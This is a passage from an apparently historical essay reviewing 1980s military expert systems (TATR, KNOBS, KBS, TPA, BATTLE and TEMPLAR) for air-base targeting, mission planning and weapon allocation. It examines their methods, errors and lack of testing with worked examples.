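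The value of a target therefore depends on what else is in short supply. If an attack destroys a third of this airfield's maintenance capacity, the maintenance limit falls from 150 sorties to 100, and the enemy loses no sorties. Destroying a third of the munitions lowers that limit from 120 to 80, and the enemy loses 20 sorties. If the attack destroys half the fuel, the enemy loses 50.

The program makes this calculation for each day of the chosen period, allowing for repairs and resupply, and adds up the results. It also estimates how many aircraft an attack on the maintenance shelters or the munitions loading area would destroy. For one type of F-16X attack, the rule assumes that each attacking aircraft can destroy one shelter, that a shelter can hold two aircraft, and that there is a 75 per cent chance of finding aircraft inside. Eight F-16Xs with a damage expectancy of 0.74 would therefore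 destroy about 8 × 0.74 × 2 × 0.75 = 8.9 aircraft, or about 6 per cent of the 150 at Airfield 1.

### Reading the sample list

The report includes a sample list for a two-day period, with sortie estimates, the total number of attacking aircraft and the total expected losses for each airfield.

| Airfield, in TATR's order | Sorties before attack | Sorties after attack | Reduction | Attacking aircraft | Expected losses |
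|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 211 | 429 | 24 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 292 | 154 | 138 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 190 | 92 | 98 | 13 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 288 | 272 | 16 | 18 | 1.8 |

Airfield 1 is an easy choice, but a targeteer might well change the order of the others. Callero and colleagues pointed out that the ranking counts all sorties equally, so the 98 from airfield 4 might be a greater threat than the 138 from airfield 2 if they involve more dangerous aircraft. The attack on airfield 4 also prevents more enemy sorties for every aircraft sent, about 7.5 compared with 4.9 at airfield 2. At airfield 3, the program proposes sending 18 aircraft to prevent 16 sorties. The 1982 version had divided the benefit by the number of attackers, but the 1984 version left this comparison to the user.

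A bigger problem with this list is that, elsewhere in the same report, TATR projects a much smaller effect from almost exactly the same attack on airfield 4. The attack uses the same numbers and types of aircraft against the same three elements, but it cuts the airfield's sorties by 14, from 190 to 176, instead of by 98. Airfield 3, last on the sample list, moves up to second place.

The report does not comment on the difference. The two lists also use different ratings and loss rates, so they probably come from different versions of the program. The smaller figure fits the published rule about shelters. Three F-16Xs attack the shelters at airfield 4 with a damage expectancy of 0.77 and should destroy about 3.5 of the airfield's 45 aircraft, or about 8 per cent, which is close to the predicted 7 per cent fall in sorties. It is hard to see how such a small attack could halve the airfield's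 sorties, unless the program treated three aircraft as able to destroy 77 per cent of all the sheltered maintenance space.

A user would have had trouble noticing this from the list. One of its columns shows how much of each element would still be working after the attack, but the figure is just one minus the damage expectancy. For the eight-aircraft attack on the shelters at airfield 1, this gives 0.26. In another printout, the program's detailed projection of the same attack leaves 0.92 of the shelters working, because the airfield has 75 of them and eight aircraft can destroy only about six. An officer who relied on the list would have thought that most of the shelters would be destroyed.

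### A planning session

An appendix to the 1984 report contains a sample session showing how a user could revise a plan. RAND wrote it as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how officers behaved. The session starts with a list of only airfields 1 and 3. The user adds airfield 2 and then tries smaller attacks.

At airfield 2, the program recommends attacking the hardened munitions stores, the hardened fuel tanks and the munitions loading area. It rates the first two as excellent targets and the loading area as good. The user asks what would happen if the aircraft attacked only the loading area. The program estimates that this would destroy four of the airfield's 70 aircraft. The rest could fly 137 sorties on the first day and 141 on the second, a total of 278, compared with 292 without an attack. The full attack would also reduce the total by 14, so sending ten F-111Xs to bomb the stores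 and tanks as well would not prevent any more sorties in those two days.

The user finds a similar saving at airfield 3. At airfield 1, dropping the attacks on munitions stores and fuel saves eight F-111Xs but lowers the predicted reduction in enemy sorties from 402 to 387. The user also replaces four F-16Xs with four F-4Xs to show that either type could do the job. The final plan for the three airfields needs 31 aircraft instead of 62. The predicted reduction in enemy sorties falls only from 434 to 419, and expected losses fall from 3.7 aircraft to 1.9.

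The user improved the program's plan by noticing that half the aircraft contributed very little, which the ranked list alone did not show. But the user found these savings by asking the same program for more projections, at least one of which depended on a doubtful assumption.

Flying from airfield 2 for two days would take about 366,000 gallons of fuel. Destroying 77 per cent of its hardened tanks would leave about 250,000 gallons, so the airfield should run short on the second day. The program predicted no such shortage, apparently because its calculations included generous resupply. In the printed calculation for the smaller attack, the figures balance only if 310,000 gallons arrive overnight. That is half the capacity of the airfield's tanks, and would bring the total to about 750,000 gallons, though the tanks hold only 620,000. The printout shows the fuel left over each day but not the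 deliveries, so the user sees that bombing the tanks is pointless without seeing that this result depends on the enemy's tankers getting through.

### Who could change the rules

RAND divided the rules into three files, according to who had the authority to change them.

| File | Contents | Who was meant to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Rules for rating targets, estimating sorties and building the plan | Normally nobody during a planning run |
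| Policy | Rules of engagement, political and geographical limits, restrictions on the use of weapons | Higher command |
| User | Attack objective, desired damage expectancy, settings for trying out different lists | The targeteer |

A targeteer could raise the desired damage expectancy from 0.70 to 0.90 and see how many more aircraft the plan would need, but was not supposed to let F-16Xs attack beyond 400 miles, even if the resulting plan looked better. The targeteer also chose the objective, which could be to reduce sorties for days, to suppress them for hours, or to destroy an airfield's ability to perform some special function. RAND had put most of its effort into the rules for the first objective.

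This arrangement kept an officer's preferences separate from a commander's orders, which is useful when someone has to review a plan. However, the restriction on changing policy seems to have been only procedural. Callero and colleagues wrote that targeteers would be "procedurally bound" not to change the policy file, but also that a user could modify any rule in the program, and they described no password or lock. If an officer relaxed a range limit as a test and forgot to restore it, the next list could include forbidden attacks without any visible sign.

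The people using TATR still had most of the responsibility for the plan. They entered intelligence reports, decided which recommendations to keep, and could choose different aircraft. The program did not limit its list to the number of aircraft available. The four attacks on the sample list required 54 F-111Xs and 29 F-16Xs, and planners in the next step of the cycle would have had to find them or cut the list. Commanders would have approved the plan, and aircrews would have flown it.

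### Damage that nobody has reported

TATR could plan several days ahead. After finishing a list, the user could have the program simulate the attacks, move to the next day and produce a new list. In a real campaign, the program would also need information on what the previous day's attacks had achieved. It used a confirmed report of a target's condition if there was one. Otherwise, if the user knew how many aircraft had reached the target, the program could estimate the damage from that number. If the user entered nothing, the program assumed that every planned attack had taken place and had done the expected damage.

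In another printed run, TATR estimates on day 1 that airfield 1 can fly 640 sorties over two days. The user applies the planned attacks, enters no report and moves to day 2. TATR now estimates that the munitions assembly area is at 35 per cent of its capacity and the hardened fuel tanks are at 36 per cent, after allowing for repairs. There are enough aircraft for 315 sorties a day, but munitions assembly limits the airfield to 237 on the first day of the new period, and fuel limits it to 191 on the second. The two-day total is 428, about a third less than the day 1 estimate.

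The new list also leaves out the hardened munitions stores at airfield 1, which the program had rated excellent on day 1. The program already counts 77 per cent of them as destroyed. It predicts that a second attack on the remaining targets will reduce the airfield's sorties from 428 to 144.

Suppose that fog had kept the aircraft on the ground on day 1 and nobody had told the program. Airfield 1 could still fly 640 sorties, and its munitions stores would be intact but missing from the list. Even if the day 2 attack went perfectly, the airfield could still fly roughly 238 sorties, the number the program had predicted after the first attack, rather than 144. If nobody corrected the data, the day 3 plan would also start from the wrong figure. Planners might send aircraft to other airfields because this one appeared nearly out of action.

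Missing reports would also tend to make the enemy look weaker than it is, much as the truck claims had in Laos. Unless someone reports otherwise, TATR assumes that no aircraft turned back and that the bombs did no worse than expected. Its repair estimates, by contrast, could be too high or too low.

In the 1982 version, the assumption could remove a dangerous airfield from the list. The program treated a target element as completely destroyed if the chance of destroying it was at least 0.70, and as undamaged otherwise. On day 1 of the printed session, the user reported that only two of three aircraft had reached Mirow's munitions. This lowered the probability of destruction to 0.57, so Mirow kept its full threat index. On day 3, aircraft attacked Mirow's fuel tanks with an estimated 0.73 chance of destroying them. The user made no report, and the program reduced the threat index from 2,088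 to zero.

Mirow, the most threatening of the nine airfields, was therefore missing from the list on day 4, even though the program estimated a 27 per cent chance that the airfield's fuel tanks had survived. The 1984 version improved on this by recording partial damage, so a small change in probability no longer made the difference between full strength and none, but it still treated the expected damage as if it had happened.

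Planners had to assume something about the damage because they prepared the next order before all the reports arrived. Assuming that nothing had been hit would have sent aircraft back to targets they had already destroyed. It would have been more cautious to plan for both success and failure. The 1984 version could save several versions of a day and return to an earlier one, so a user could have compared a plan in which the attack worked with one in which it failed. The program did not do this automatically, and the planner had to remember that yesterday's damage was only an estimate.

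### How far RAND tested it

RAND tested TATR by letting selected targeteers use it, then revised the rules in response. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but the 1984 report omits how many targeteers took part, how many cases they examined, and where they disagreed with the program.

None of the published accounts reports a controlled test. RAND's summary of the 1981 note mentions early experiments and the hypothesis that an expert system would improve targeting, but gives no result. The 1982 note reports only general agreement among the targeteers who reviewed the first version. The 1984 report does not compare plans made with TATR to plans made without it, or describe a blind review like the MYCIN team's. The hypothesis may have been right, but these reports do not contain enough evidence to tell.

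A realistic test would also have needed better data. The airfields came from a training exercise, and RAND had invented the figures for aircraft and weapons. The team considered them realistic enough for research. They were adequate for checking whether the rules worked together, but not whether an attack would reduce an airfield's sorties by the predicted amount.

Even the rules and displays were not fully checked. The database printed in the final report shows airfield 1 with 850,000 gallons of fuel and a daily consumption of 140,000, so the fuel would last 6.07 days. The table lists 5.64 days for fuel and 6.07 for munitions. The two figures are swapped, as they are for the other three airfields. The daily consumption also matches the needs of airfield 1's 50 Floggers alone, without its 100 Farmers, another Soviet-designed fighter. If both types flew at their full rate, the fuel would last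 about two days. RAND may have left out the Farmers on purpose, but the swap is plainly a mistake, and nobody caught it before publication.

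## KNOBS and BATTLE: planning one mission and sharing out weapons

TATR's sample list called for 83 aircraft, which other planners had to find. Two programs from the same years were built for that next step. KNOBS, which the MITRE Corporation began in 1978, helped a planner choose the aircraft, base and weapons for one mission at a time, and reported incompatible choices. BATTLE, from the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, divided a set of weapons among a set of targets, seeking the best overall division. An officer could accept or reject either program's proposals.

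### A mission as a form

MITRE is a non-profit engineering organisation that worked mainly for the U.S. Air Force. *KNOBS* (Engelman, Berg and Bischoff, 1979) presented the KNOBS program as an experiment towards an automated, "extremely flexible" consultant for planning air missions. *Artificial Intelligence at MITRE* (Katz, 1985) recounts that MITRE first paid for the work itself, and that Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State, later took over the funding. KNOBS began as a simple rule-based program, and its builders added frames, constraints and an English-language interface as they demanded more of it.

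*OCA Mission Planning*, a study for the Rome laboratory by Courand, O'Reilly and Payne (1984), gives the fullest description of KNOBS. In their account, KNOBS stored a frame for a typical offensive counter-air mission, which is an attack on enemy air power, usually at its bases. Its slots included the target, the time over the target, the desired probability of destroying it, the defences, the type of aircraft, their base and weapons, any air refuelling, and the call signs and radio frequencies. The planner could choose any slot to fill.

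Many of the program's constraints involved several slots. An aircraft's range, for instance, limits which combinations of aircraft, base and target are possible, so the program could test this constraint only when it had all three.

A planner could enter a value in a slot, leave the slot to the program, or limit the choices, for example to bases in Britain. KNOBS followed these limits when it filled in the rest. For an open slot, it could list the acceptable values and rank them by how well they suited the mission. Katz describes the same procedure in KNEECAP, a program that MITRE derived from KNOBS to plan astronauts' activities aboard the Space Shuttle. KNEECAP ranked the choices for each slot based on what the user had already entered in the others.

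In 1984 the KNOBS database covered 53 tactical units at eight air bases in Germany and Britain, and about 700 targets, most of them in East Germany. It also contained rules of tactical doctrine and the speed and range of 18 types of aircraft. Courand and colleagues described the data as a plausible scenario, not meant to be accurate.

### From a blank form to a finished mission

The mission below is invented, but it follows the steps that Courand and colleagues describe. The planner picks the "new mission" option from a menu and gets a blank form. The planner enters the runway at Northfield as the target, 06:30 as the time over the target, and 0.70 as the desired probability of destroying it. KNOBS needed only these three entries and could search for the rest, but this planner wants to use F-4s and enters them in the aircraft slot. No rule forbids F-4s against Northfield, so the entry stands.

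The planner then enters Ashby, in England, as their base. Ashby is 480 miles from the target, but according to the database, the F-4 can reach only 350 miles without refuelling. KNOBS now has all the data required to check the range constraint, finds that it fails, and reports the conflict. The planner switches to the explanation mode to find out why. KNOBS keeps a record of its reasoning steps and translates them into English, so the planner can see that the base is too far from the target.

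Ashby would work for an aircraft with a longer range, or for F-4s that refueled from a tanker. The planner has to decide which entry to change, and keeps the F-4s. In enumeration mode, KNOBS lists two bases that satisfy the constraints, ranking Kronfeld, 210 miles from the target, above Marbach, 330 miles from it. The planner accepts Kronfeld and types FINISH, the command for automatic planning. KNOBS then fills the remaining slots, printing a trace of its search as it does so. It rejects bombs that the pilot aims by eye, because the cloud ceiling at Northfield is 2,000 feet, and picks bombs that the crew aims by radar.

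| Slot | Final entry | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Northfield, runway | Planner |
| Time over target | 06:30 | Planner |
| Probability of destroying it | 0.70 | Planner |
| Aircraft | F-4 | Planner |
| Base | Kronfeld (Ashby rejected) | Planner, from the program's list |
| Weapons | Radar-aimed bombs | Program |
| Refuelling | None | Program |
| Call sign and frequency | Next ones free | Program |

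The form is now complete and breaks none of the stored rules. Courand and colleagues called this consistency the program's primary goal. It is useful because a tired planner can easily send aircraft beyond their range. The planner still had to judge whether the runway was worth attacking at 06:30.

KNOBS assigned aircraft and weapons to one target at a time, which was also a problem. Suppose the Northfield mission has taken the F-4s at Kronfeld, although F-4s from Marbach could have flown it. If a more important target comes up an hour later and only the Kronfeld F-4s can reach it, someone has to notice this and reopen the first form.

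Changing one slot in a plan can also upset others. By 1985 MITRE was building a successor, the KNOBS Replanning System, which was meant to revise a plan when events went wrong while changing the rest as little as possible. KNEECAP already did this in a limited way, with rules that started replanning when a change in the database, such as a report of broken equipment, made the current plan invalid. In a strike planner, the same mechanism could respond to damage at Kronfeld if somebody had entered it in the database.

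Katz reports no trial comparing KNOBS missions with missions officers planned by hand. As with TATR, the made-up data would have limited what such a trial could show. The planner decided whether to keep the program's entries. The missions were laboratory exercises, so no commander had to approve one for execution.

### KBS was a different program

KBS, an expert system for planning in a crisis, was separate from KNOBS, though the two are easily confused because both names are short for "knowledge-based system". Benoit, Lemmon and Slander (1982) described it in *KBS*, a MITRE demonstration report published by Rome Air Development Center. KBS came from MITRE's office in McLean, Virginia, and KNOBS from the one in Bedford, Massachusetts. KBS grew out of a 1977 project to help officers write accurate crisis messages. Its builders learned that a program could not check a message without knowing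 a good deal about the situation behind it, so they moved on to planning the whole response.

KBS planned an aerial show of force rather than a strike. In a show of force, one country sends aircraft to another to discourage an attack. To avoid classified data, the builders treated American states as independent countries, with Oregon threatening California and Texas sending help. The program chose aircraft, air bases in California, and routes that avoided hostile airspace. Katz lists KBS as a forerunner of another program from the Washington-area office, not of KNOBS or its successor.

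Both programs used frames and let the user make some choices and delegate others. In KBS the user could override any decision, ask for the reasons behind it, and develop several plans side by side. The builders removed facilities from some of the Californian bases in the database to see whether the program would detect the gaps and find replacement equipment. This is a good test because the testers know in advance which faults the planner should find.

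Benoit and colleagues considered their goals met, but wrote that they had not yet shown that a system like KBS could work in an operational setting. KBS had no connection to the live databases and covered only one kind of crisis. They recommended running an improved version alongside the existing methods in a military exercise and comparing the two. The same advice would have suited KNOBS, since the 1982 demonstration is not evidence that it worked.

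### Passing a target list to KNOBS

KNOBS started from a target that someone had already chosen. An obvious next step was to get the targets from another program, and the Rome laboratory had one, the target prioritisation aid (TPA). Like TATR, TPA ranked enemy air bases for attack, but it started from the number of friendly sorties available. It ranked each base by the reduction in the number of sorties the base could fly, divided by the number of attacking sorties.

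Suppose a base flies 200 sorties a day. In Courand and colleagues' example, destroying a command post cuts a base's sorties by 20 per cent for 24 hours, which would be 40 sorties here. If the attack takes four aircraft, it prevents 10 enemy sorties per aircraft sent. Suppose also that destroying the fuel would prevent 100 sorties but take 20 aircraft, or 5 per aircraft. TPA would put the command post first, whereas TATR ranked airfields by the total reduction in sorties.

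TPA's percentages were expert estimates for a standard Warsaw Pact air base with ten kinds of component. The program could hold estimates from six experts, but only two sets existed in 1984, and the user chose between them.

Courand and colleagues at Advanced Information & Decision Systems, a California company, examined how to connect TPA, KNOBS and a third program that planned the route to the target. They worked from the programs' documentation and from visits to an Air Force headquarters and an exercise, and did not run the programs together. Their study is still the best evidence of what would have happened to a target list on its way into KNOBS.

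The three programs had been written separately and ran on different systems. TPA was written in the language APL and ran on a VAX computer under the UNIX operating system. KNOBS used Interlisp under TOPS-20, and the route planner used Fortran and Interlisp on a VAX under VMS. Converting files between them was a nuisance, but programmers knew how to do it. The harder problem was that each program was built on its own assumptions about which objects were important and how to reason about them. Courand and colleagues saw no reason to expect separately built programs to agree on this.

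The programs, for example, treated aircraft differently. TPA measured the force needed for an attack in "F-111 equivalents", KNOBS chose among 18 types of aircraft, and the route planner contained the turning and climbing limits of only the F-111F. In the example above, TPA called for 4 F-111s against the command post and 20 against the fuel. If only F-4s were available to KNOBS, the attacks might need 12 against the command post and 24 against the fuel. The attack on the command post would then prevent 3.3 enemy sorties per aircraft and the attack on the fuel 4.2, so the fuel should come first. Converting the number of F-111s into a number of F-4s is therefore not enough, because the choice of aircraft can change which target TPA should have recommended.

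The probabilities do not match either. TPA estimated the number of aircraft needed for each target by assuming a 70 per cent chance of doing the maximum damage. In KNOBS, the planner entered a separate probability. If the planner enters 0.90, and the aircraft attack independently, the mission needs about 1.9 times as many aircraft as TPA had allowed. TPA would already have assigned the extra aircraft to targets further down the list.

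The programs also kept separate records of the same targets. A user could tell TPA about the previous day's attacks so that it would lower its estimate of what was left to destroy, but KNOBS had its own target file. Unless someone updated both, KNOBS could plan a consistent mission against a fuel store that TPA had recorded as destroyed. The programs' work also overlapped, since each did some of the targeting and weaponeering, and they could reach different answers.

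This left the user a fair amount of work. The user would have taken a ranked target from TPA, decided on a time and a probability, entered them in KNOBS, and gone back to TPA if KNOBS could not find the aircraft. The proposed design put an interface between the two programs to convert the output, check constraints and assess the plan as a whole. Results from the route planner could also adjust TPA's costs. Courand and colleagues considered three levels of automation for keeping the databases in agreement, and the lowest still relied on a person.

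Courand and colleagues judged that combining the programs was feasible and recommended doing it. They predicted a significant improvement in missions, and thought that achieving the same gain without such a tool would probably require sizable increases in aircraft, people and supplies. Nobody had yet joined the programs, so the prediction was untested. They also counted nine levels of planning behind an air tasking order, spread over several organisations with their own data, and found that guidance often got lost when people handed it on. There was no systematic way to check that the parts of a plan agreed with each other. They advised designing the connections so that individual programs could be replaced, because they expected TEMPLAR, which used the same form-filling approach for a whole tasking order, to replace KNOBS before long.

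### How fast the allocation problem grows

A good choice for one target can be a bad choice for the whole list. KNOBS left this difficulty to the planner, and BATTLE addressed it. Having a computer score every possible plan and keep the best one works only for small problems.

If each weapon fires at one target, the number of possible plans for *T* targets and *W* weapons is *T* to the power *W*. The table assumes a computer that scores a million plans per second, a very generous assumption for 1985.

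| Weapons | Targets | Possible plans | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 0.003 seconds |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 15 | 15 | about 440 quadrillion | about 14,000 years |

Some real problems are easier. If the ten weapons are identical guns in the same place, only the number of guns firing at each target matters, which leaves only 92,378 different plans. Others are harder, because a commander may also hold a weapon back or fire it several times. A faster computer does not help much, since one more weapon in the last row multiplies the work by 15. The general problem is what computer scientists call NP-complete, and nobody has found a method for such problems that always gives the best answer and avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

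Some numerical methods avoided trying every plan, but Katz noted that standard techniques from operations research need constraints in a suitable mathematical form, and many real military constraints are non-linear or not numerical at all. He also criticized expert systems that generate one plan after another until they find one that breaks no rule. He called this "intolerably slow" for scheduling and added that the first solution found is not usually the cheapest.

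### How BATTLE scored and searched

The Naval Research Laboratory developed BATTLE for the U.S. Marine Corps. *Decision support system for fire support command and control*, a 1983 article in *Signal* magazine, describes how BATTLE was meant to fit into a larger system for coordinating artillery and air support. Forward observers, who watch the enemy from near the front, would report targets through digital terminals, and BATTLE would use their reports to recommend which weapons should fire at which targets.

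*An expert system for a resource allocation problem* (Slagle and Hamburger, 1985) describes how BATTLE assigns weapons to targets in two phases. BATTLE first estimates how effective each weapon would be against each target. It then searches for the plan with the largest expected reduction in the total value of the targets.

The estimates come from a network that a military specialist builds in advance. Facts go in at the bottom, and the score for one weapon and one target comes out at the top. At each junction, an operator combines the values below it. A logical operator might reduce the score to zero if the target is out of range. A Bayesian operator adjusts a probability given new evidence, such as a second observer reporting the same rockets. The specialist can define another type of operator if neither of these fits.

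The scores alone do not determine the plan. In an invented example, a rocket battery is worth 100 points and a truck column 60. Gun A has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the battery and a 70 per cent chance of destroying the trucks. Gun B has a 70 per cent chance against the battery and only 10 per cent against the trucks. If both guns fire at the battery, its chance of survival is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the expected reduction is 94 points.

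| Gun A fires at | Gun B fires at | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Battery | 94 |
| Battery | Trucks | 86 |
| Trucks | Battery | 112 |
| Trucks | Trucks | 44 |

Gun A is better than gun B against both targets, and its best single shot is at the battery. An officer or a program that starts with that shot can score at most 94 points. The best plan sends gun A against the other, less valuable target because gun B is almost useless there.

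BATTLE arranged such plans in a tree. The first level branches by what gun A does, the next by what gun B does, and so on, until each path from the top is a complete plan. The program built only parts of the tree, using the effectiveness scores to decide which branches to follow and which to drop, or prune.

Some ways of pruning are safe. Suppose the program has already found the plan worth 112 points and is now checking the branch where gun A fires at the battery. That shot is worth 80 points and gun B can add at most 14, so no plan on this branch can exceed 94. The program can drop the branch without missing a better plan. With ten guns and ten targets, dropping one branch at the first level removes a billion plans.

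Other search methods are faster but can miss the best plan. If the program considered only the most effective gun for each target, it would pick gun A for both and never find the plan worth 112. Whether BATTLE's plans can be called the best therefore depends on how it searches. An early paper with the same title as the *Signal* article claims that the search finds a "globally optimal" plan, but the abstract of Slagle and Hamburger's 1985 article refers only to "good" plans. The weaker claim matters little, because a commander under fire is usually better off with a good plan in time than a perfect one too late.

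In either case, an error in the scores can cancel the gain from searching. If gun A's real chance against the trucks is 40 per cent instead of 70, the supposedly best plan is worth 94 points, the same as firing both guns at the battery.

### Choosing what to ask

When the observers' reports lacked facts that the network needed, BATTLE could prompt the user for them. Slagle and Gaynor (1983), in *Expert System Consultation Control Strategy*, regarded this as a bottleneck because each request lengthens the consultation. They had BATTLE rank its questions by merit, which is roughly the probable importance of the answer divided by the difficulty of getting it.

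As a simplified example, suppose an answer about the available shells would probably change one value in the network by 0.5, and each unit of change there moves the final score by 0.4. The importance of the question is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the answer takes one minute to get, its merit is 0.2 per minute. Confirming that the rocket battery is still in place might change the score by 0.5 but require a 25-minute patrol, for a merit of 0.02 per minute, so BATTLE would ask about the shells first. Slagle and Gaynor gave a procedure for calculating merit in any network whose formulas are smooth enough that the effect of a small change in one value on the next can be calculated. In their experience, choosing questions by merit made consultations efficient.

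This is a sensible way to use a commander's time, but it can delay the most important question because the answer is hard to get. If the commander stops after the easy questions, the plan may assign guns to a battery that has left. Some of the easy answers may not affect the plan. In the two-gun example, the best plan stays the same when gun A's chance against the battery rises from 80 to 90 per cent.

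### Marine testers and a wrong exponent

The laboratory was also working on a related program, the Marine Artillery Consultant, for officers who assign artillery to targets. Their workload varied widely, and at busy times the program was to condense information for them or take over some of their tasks, even if it did them less efficiently. JAYCOR's *Knowledge Engineering for the Marine Artillery Consultant Decision Aid* (1985) describes the program's development and how the contractor's staff then combined ideas from it with BATTLE.

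The consultant's first version used tables of values for factors such as terrain, the type and size of the target, and whether the ground was sand or rock. The builders took the values from interviews with experienced Marines and from the US military's standard manual on the effects of munitions. The program put the values into long formulas with exponents, which made some of its behaviour hard to predict.

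The team switched to a new formula but left the old table values in place. The old values ran from 0 to 1, while the new formula was designed for values up to about 10. As a result, one exponent was always above 80, and the program gave very different answers. For comparison, 0.9 to the power of 10 is about 0.35, but 0.9 to the power of 80 is about 0.0002. The team corrected the equations and tables. The fault was similar to the mismatch between TPA and KNOBS, except that a single team had made both parts.

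An error that large is easy to spot, but one that moved a gun from the best target to the third best might have gone unnoticed. A Marine expert tried out the consultant, and the team changed or removed features that Marines and laboratory staff disliked. According to JAYCOR, the testers' comments led mainly to clearer displays, better protection against typing errors and another new formula. JAYCOR's account does not compare the program's assignments with those of officers working without it.

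The team also gave BATTLE an alarm, which stopped the search after a time set by the user and displayed the best plan found so far. This suits artillery, where the targets may move within minutes. However, an interrupted search may miss the plan that the program would have scored highest, and the officer would need to know how much of the tree the program had left unexplored.

BATTLE only recommended a plan. Observers reported the targets, the commander answered the program's questions and decided whether to use the plan, and gun crews or pilots would have carried it out. In September 1983 the laboratory demonstrated the artillery consultant to Rear Admiral Kollmorgen, the Chief of Naval Research, who received it favourably. He saw a map on a colour screen, with lines joining the weapons to their targets. JAYCOR's staff found that untrained users understood this display much more easily than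 columns of numbers. However, it would not have revealed an error in the underlying calculation, such as a wrong exponent.

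## TEMPLAR: a program that drafted a whole air tasking order

KNOBS planned one mission at a time, and the planner had to remember which aircraft were already assigned to other missions. TEMPLAR, the Tactical Expert Mission Planner, drafted all the missions for a period together, including the escorts, patrols and tankers. The defence contractor TRW developed it for the Rome laboratory between September 1985 and December 1988, with DARPA as sponsor.

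In TRW's final report on the project, *Tactical Expert Mission Planner (TEMPLAR)*, Siska, Press and Lipinski called it a success because it showed that artificial intelligence could handle a full-size air tasking order. TRW, as the contractor, had an interest in that verdict. But the report is also unusually open about what went wrong, and most of the evidence against the program comes from the people who built it.

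TRW delivered an "advanced development model", a version for demonstration and trial, not for daily use. The Air Force installed three copies. One ended up with the Ninth Air Force in South Carolina, the headquarters whose planners had served as the project's experts. The same headquarters ran the American air war against Iraq in 1991.

### Turning a manual method into a program

When the project began, the Ninth Air Force planned almost entirely by hand. Two spreadsheets helped staff track sorties and tankers, and a separate computer system stored the order as they typed it in. The planning methods had developed over years and were mostly unwritten. Many existed to limit the number of alternatives so that people could finish in time.

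TRW therefore had to build an ordinary planning system, with forms for people to fill in, before it could add programs that filled in the forms. The forms were nearly complete only about six months before the final delivery, and until then the team could not go through the planning knowledge in detail with the users. Contract paperwork had taken up most of the first year, and the experts did not walk the team through the complete planning process until close to the end. The team then had to rework large parts of the program because of what it had learned. It estimated that it may have rewritten as much as 60 per cent of the code over the whole project.

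TEMPLAR was very large for its time. Siska and colleagues put it at almost 350,000 lines of LISP, a language widely used in artificial intelligence. Their detailed count is 336,288 lines, including 185,787 lines of LISP code for running TEMPLAR itself, about 81,000 lines of software-generated definitions of forms and windows, and about 26,000 lines of data for a classified scenario.

TEMPLAR stored its information about the war in frames and attached conditions to them, so that storing a new value could trigger a check. The knowledge base held between 50,000 and 100,000 frames. These included frames for individual missions, aircraft, air bases and on-screen forms, so the total is not a count of pieces of expertise. TRW concluded that a system made only of rules would have been impractical at this scale.

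### Four planners for four kinds of work

TEMPLAR started from targets that had already been nominated and ranked; it did not choose them. Each target had a planning worksheet that listed weaponeering options, such as a type of aircraft and a bomb load. Four separate planning modules then worked on the order.

| Planner | What it added to the order | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Package planner | Attacks and the flights that support them | Search, one target at a time |
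| Flow planner | Patrols and close air support | Trying every suitable unit for each request |
| Refuelling planner | Tanker missions | Calculation of which refuellings one tanker can reach |
| Mission line planner | Mission numbers, call signs, identification codes | Taking the next free valid entry |

The package planner did the work closest to what KNOBS had done. It first estimated how many aircraft the day would need if every target got its first weaponeering choice. For each target, it then worked out which aircraft could reach both the target and a tanker from their bases, and in what order to try them. Finally, it put the targets in order.

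The order in which the program planned attacks could differ from the commander's priorities. In the report's example, an air base is the top target and a missile site in front of it ranks lower. The missile site threatens aircraft flying to the base, so the program plans the attack on the site first. If a planner has set that attack for 07:30, the program will not schedule the attack on the base before then.

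For each target in turn, the program took the first weaponeering option that met all the constraints. It tried to combine the attack with a nearby one it had already planned, so the two could share a tanker. It then added supporting flights: aircraft to mark the target with a laser if the bombs needed it, fighter escorts, and "Wild Weasels", which attack the radars of missile batteries. If there was not enough Wild Weasel support, it tried to add a jamming aircraft.

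Taking the first option that works is fast, but it can use up aircraft that a later target needs, such as the F-4s at Kronfeld in the KNOBS example. The program's preliminary estimate of the day's demand could have shown such a shortage, but Siska and colleagues do not explain how the planner used the estimate.

The supporting flights posed a similar risk. The program planned the attack first and left out an escort or a Wild Weasel mission if it ran short of aircraft or fuel. Siska and colleagues describe no later step that cancelled the attack in that case. A planner reading the draft would have had to notice that a package was going in without protection.

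The flow planner handled missions that have no particular target, such as defensive patrols and close air support, which keep aircraft available over an area for a period of time. If a commander wants two fighters over an area from 06:00 to 18:00 and each pair can stay for 90 minutes, the order needs eight pairs, or 16 sorties. The planner chose the closest unit that was in range and had sorties left at the right time. It could try every combination of unit and aircraft because there were so few.

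TEMPLAR handled requests one at a time, in order of priority and then in the order they appeared on the form. If nobody had entered priorities, a request's position on the form could decide which area got the last available fighters.

Refuelling was the hardest of the four problems. The program listed every refuelling the order required and worked out which ones a single tanker could reach one after another. For example, a tanker that finishes one refuelling at 08:00 can make another 200 miles away at 08:40, because the flight takes half an hour at 400 miles per hour. The program linked the refuellings into routes until every refuelling was on a route, and then looked for tankers to fly the routes.

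The routes depended on estimates of how much fuel each aircraft would burn. TRW had hoped to get fuel software from an earlier Air Force project, but testing revealed too many problems, so TRW used the simplified formulas from the Ninth Air Force's spreadsheet. Suppose eight aircraft need 10,000 pounds of fuel each and the tanker can give away 90,000, which leaves 10,000 pounds to spare. If the aircraft burn a fifth more than the formula predicts, they need 96,000 pounds, and at least one has to turn back.

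Siska and colleagues wrote that the refuelling planner seemed to make sensible decisions but was only a first attempt at "an ill-defined problem". Some of its rules of thumb had not been validated. Tankers limited how many aircraft the package planner could send and how far, so a fault in the refuelling planner could spread through the whole order.

### How a person and the program shared a plan

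TRW took the idea of mixed-initiative planning from KNOBS, in which the person and the program can take turns filling in parts of the same plan. Every field on a form corresponded to a slot in a frame, and TEMPLAR recorded whether each frame belonged to the user or to the program. The next time it ran, the program could replace its own entries but not the user's, which were "sacrosanct".

A planner could therefore have the program draft a package, change the parts that looked wrong, and run it again to see the effects. The planner could also ask for help with a single field, one mission, one worksheet or the whole order. As in KNOBS, the program could list the permitted values for many fields and rank them for some. To try out an idea, a planner could make an experimental copy of part of the plan and later merge it with the original.

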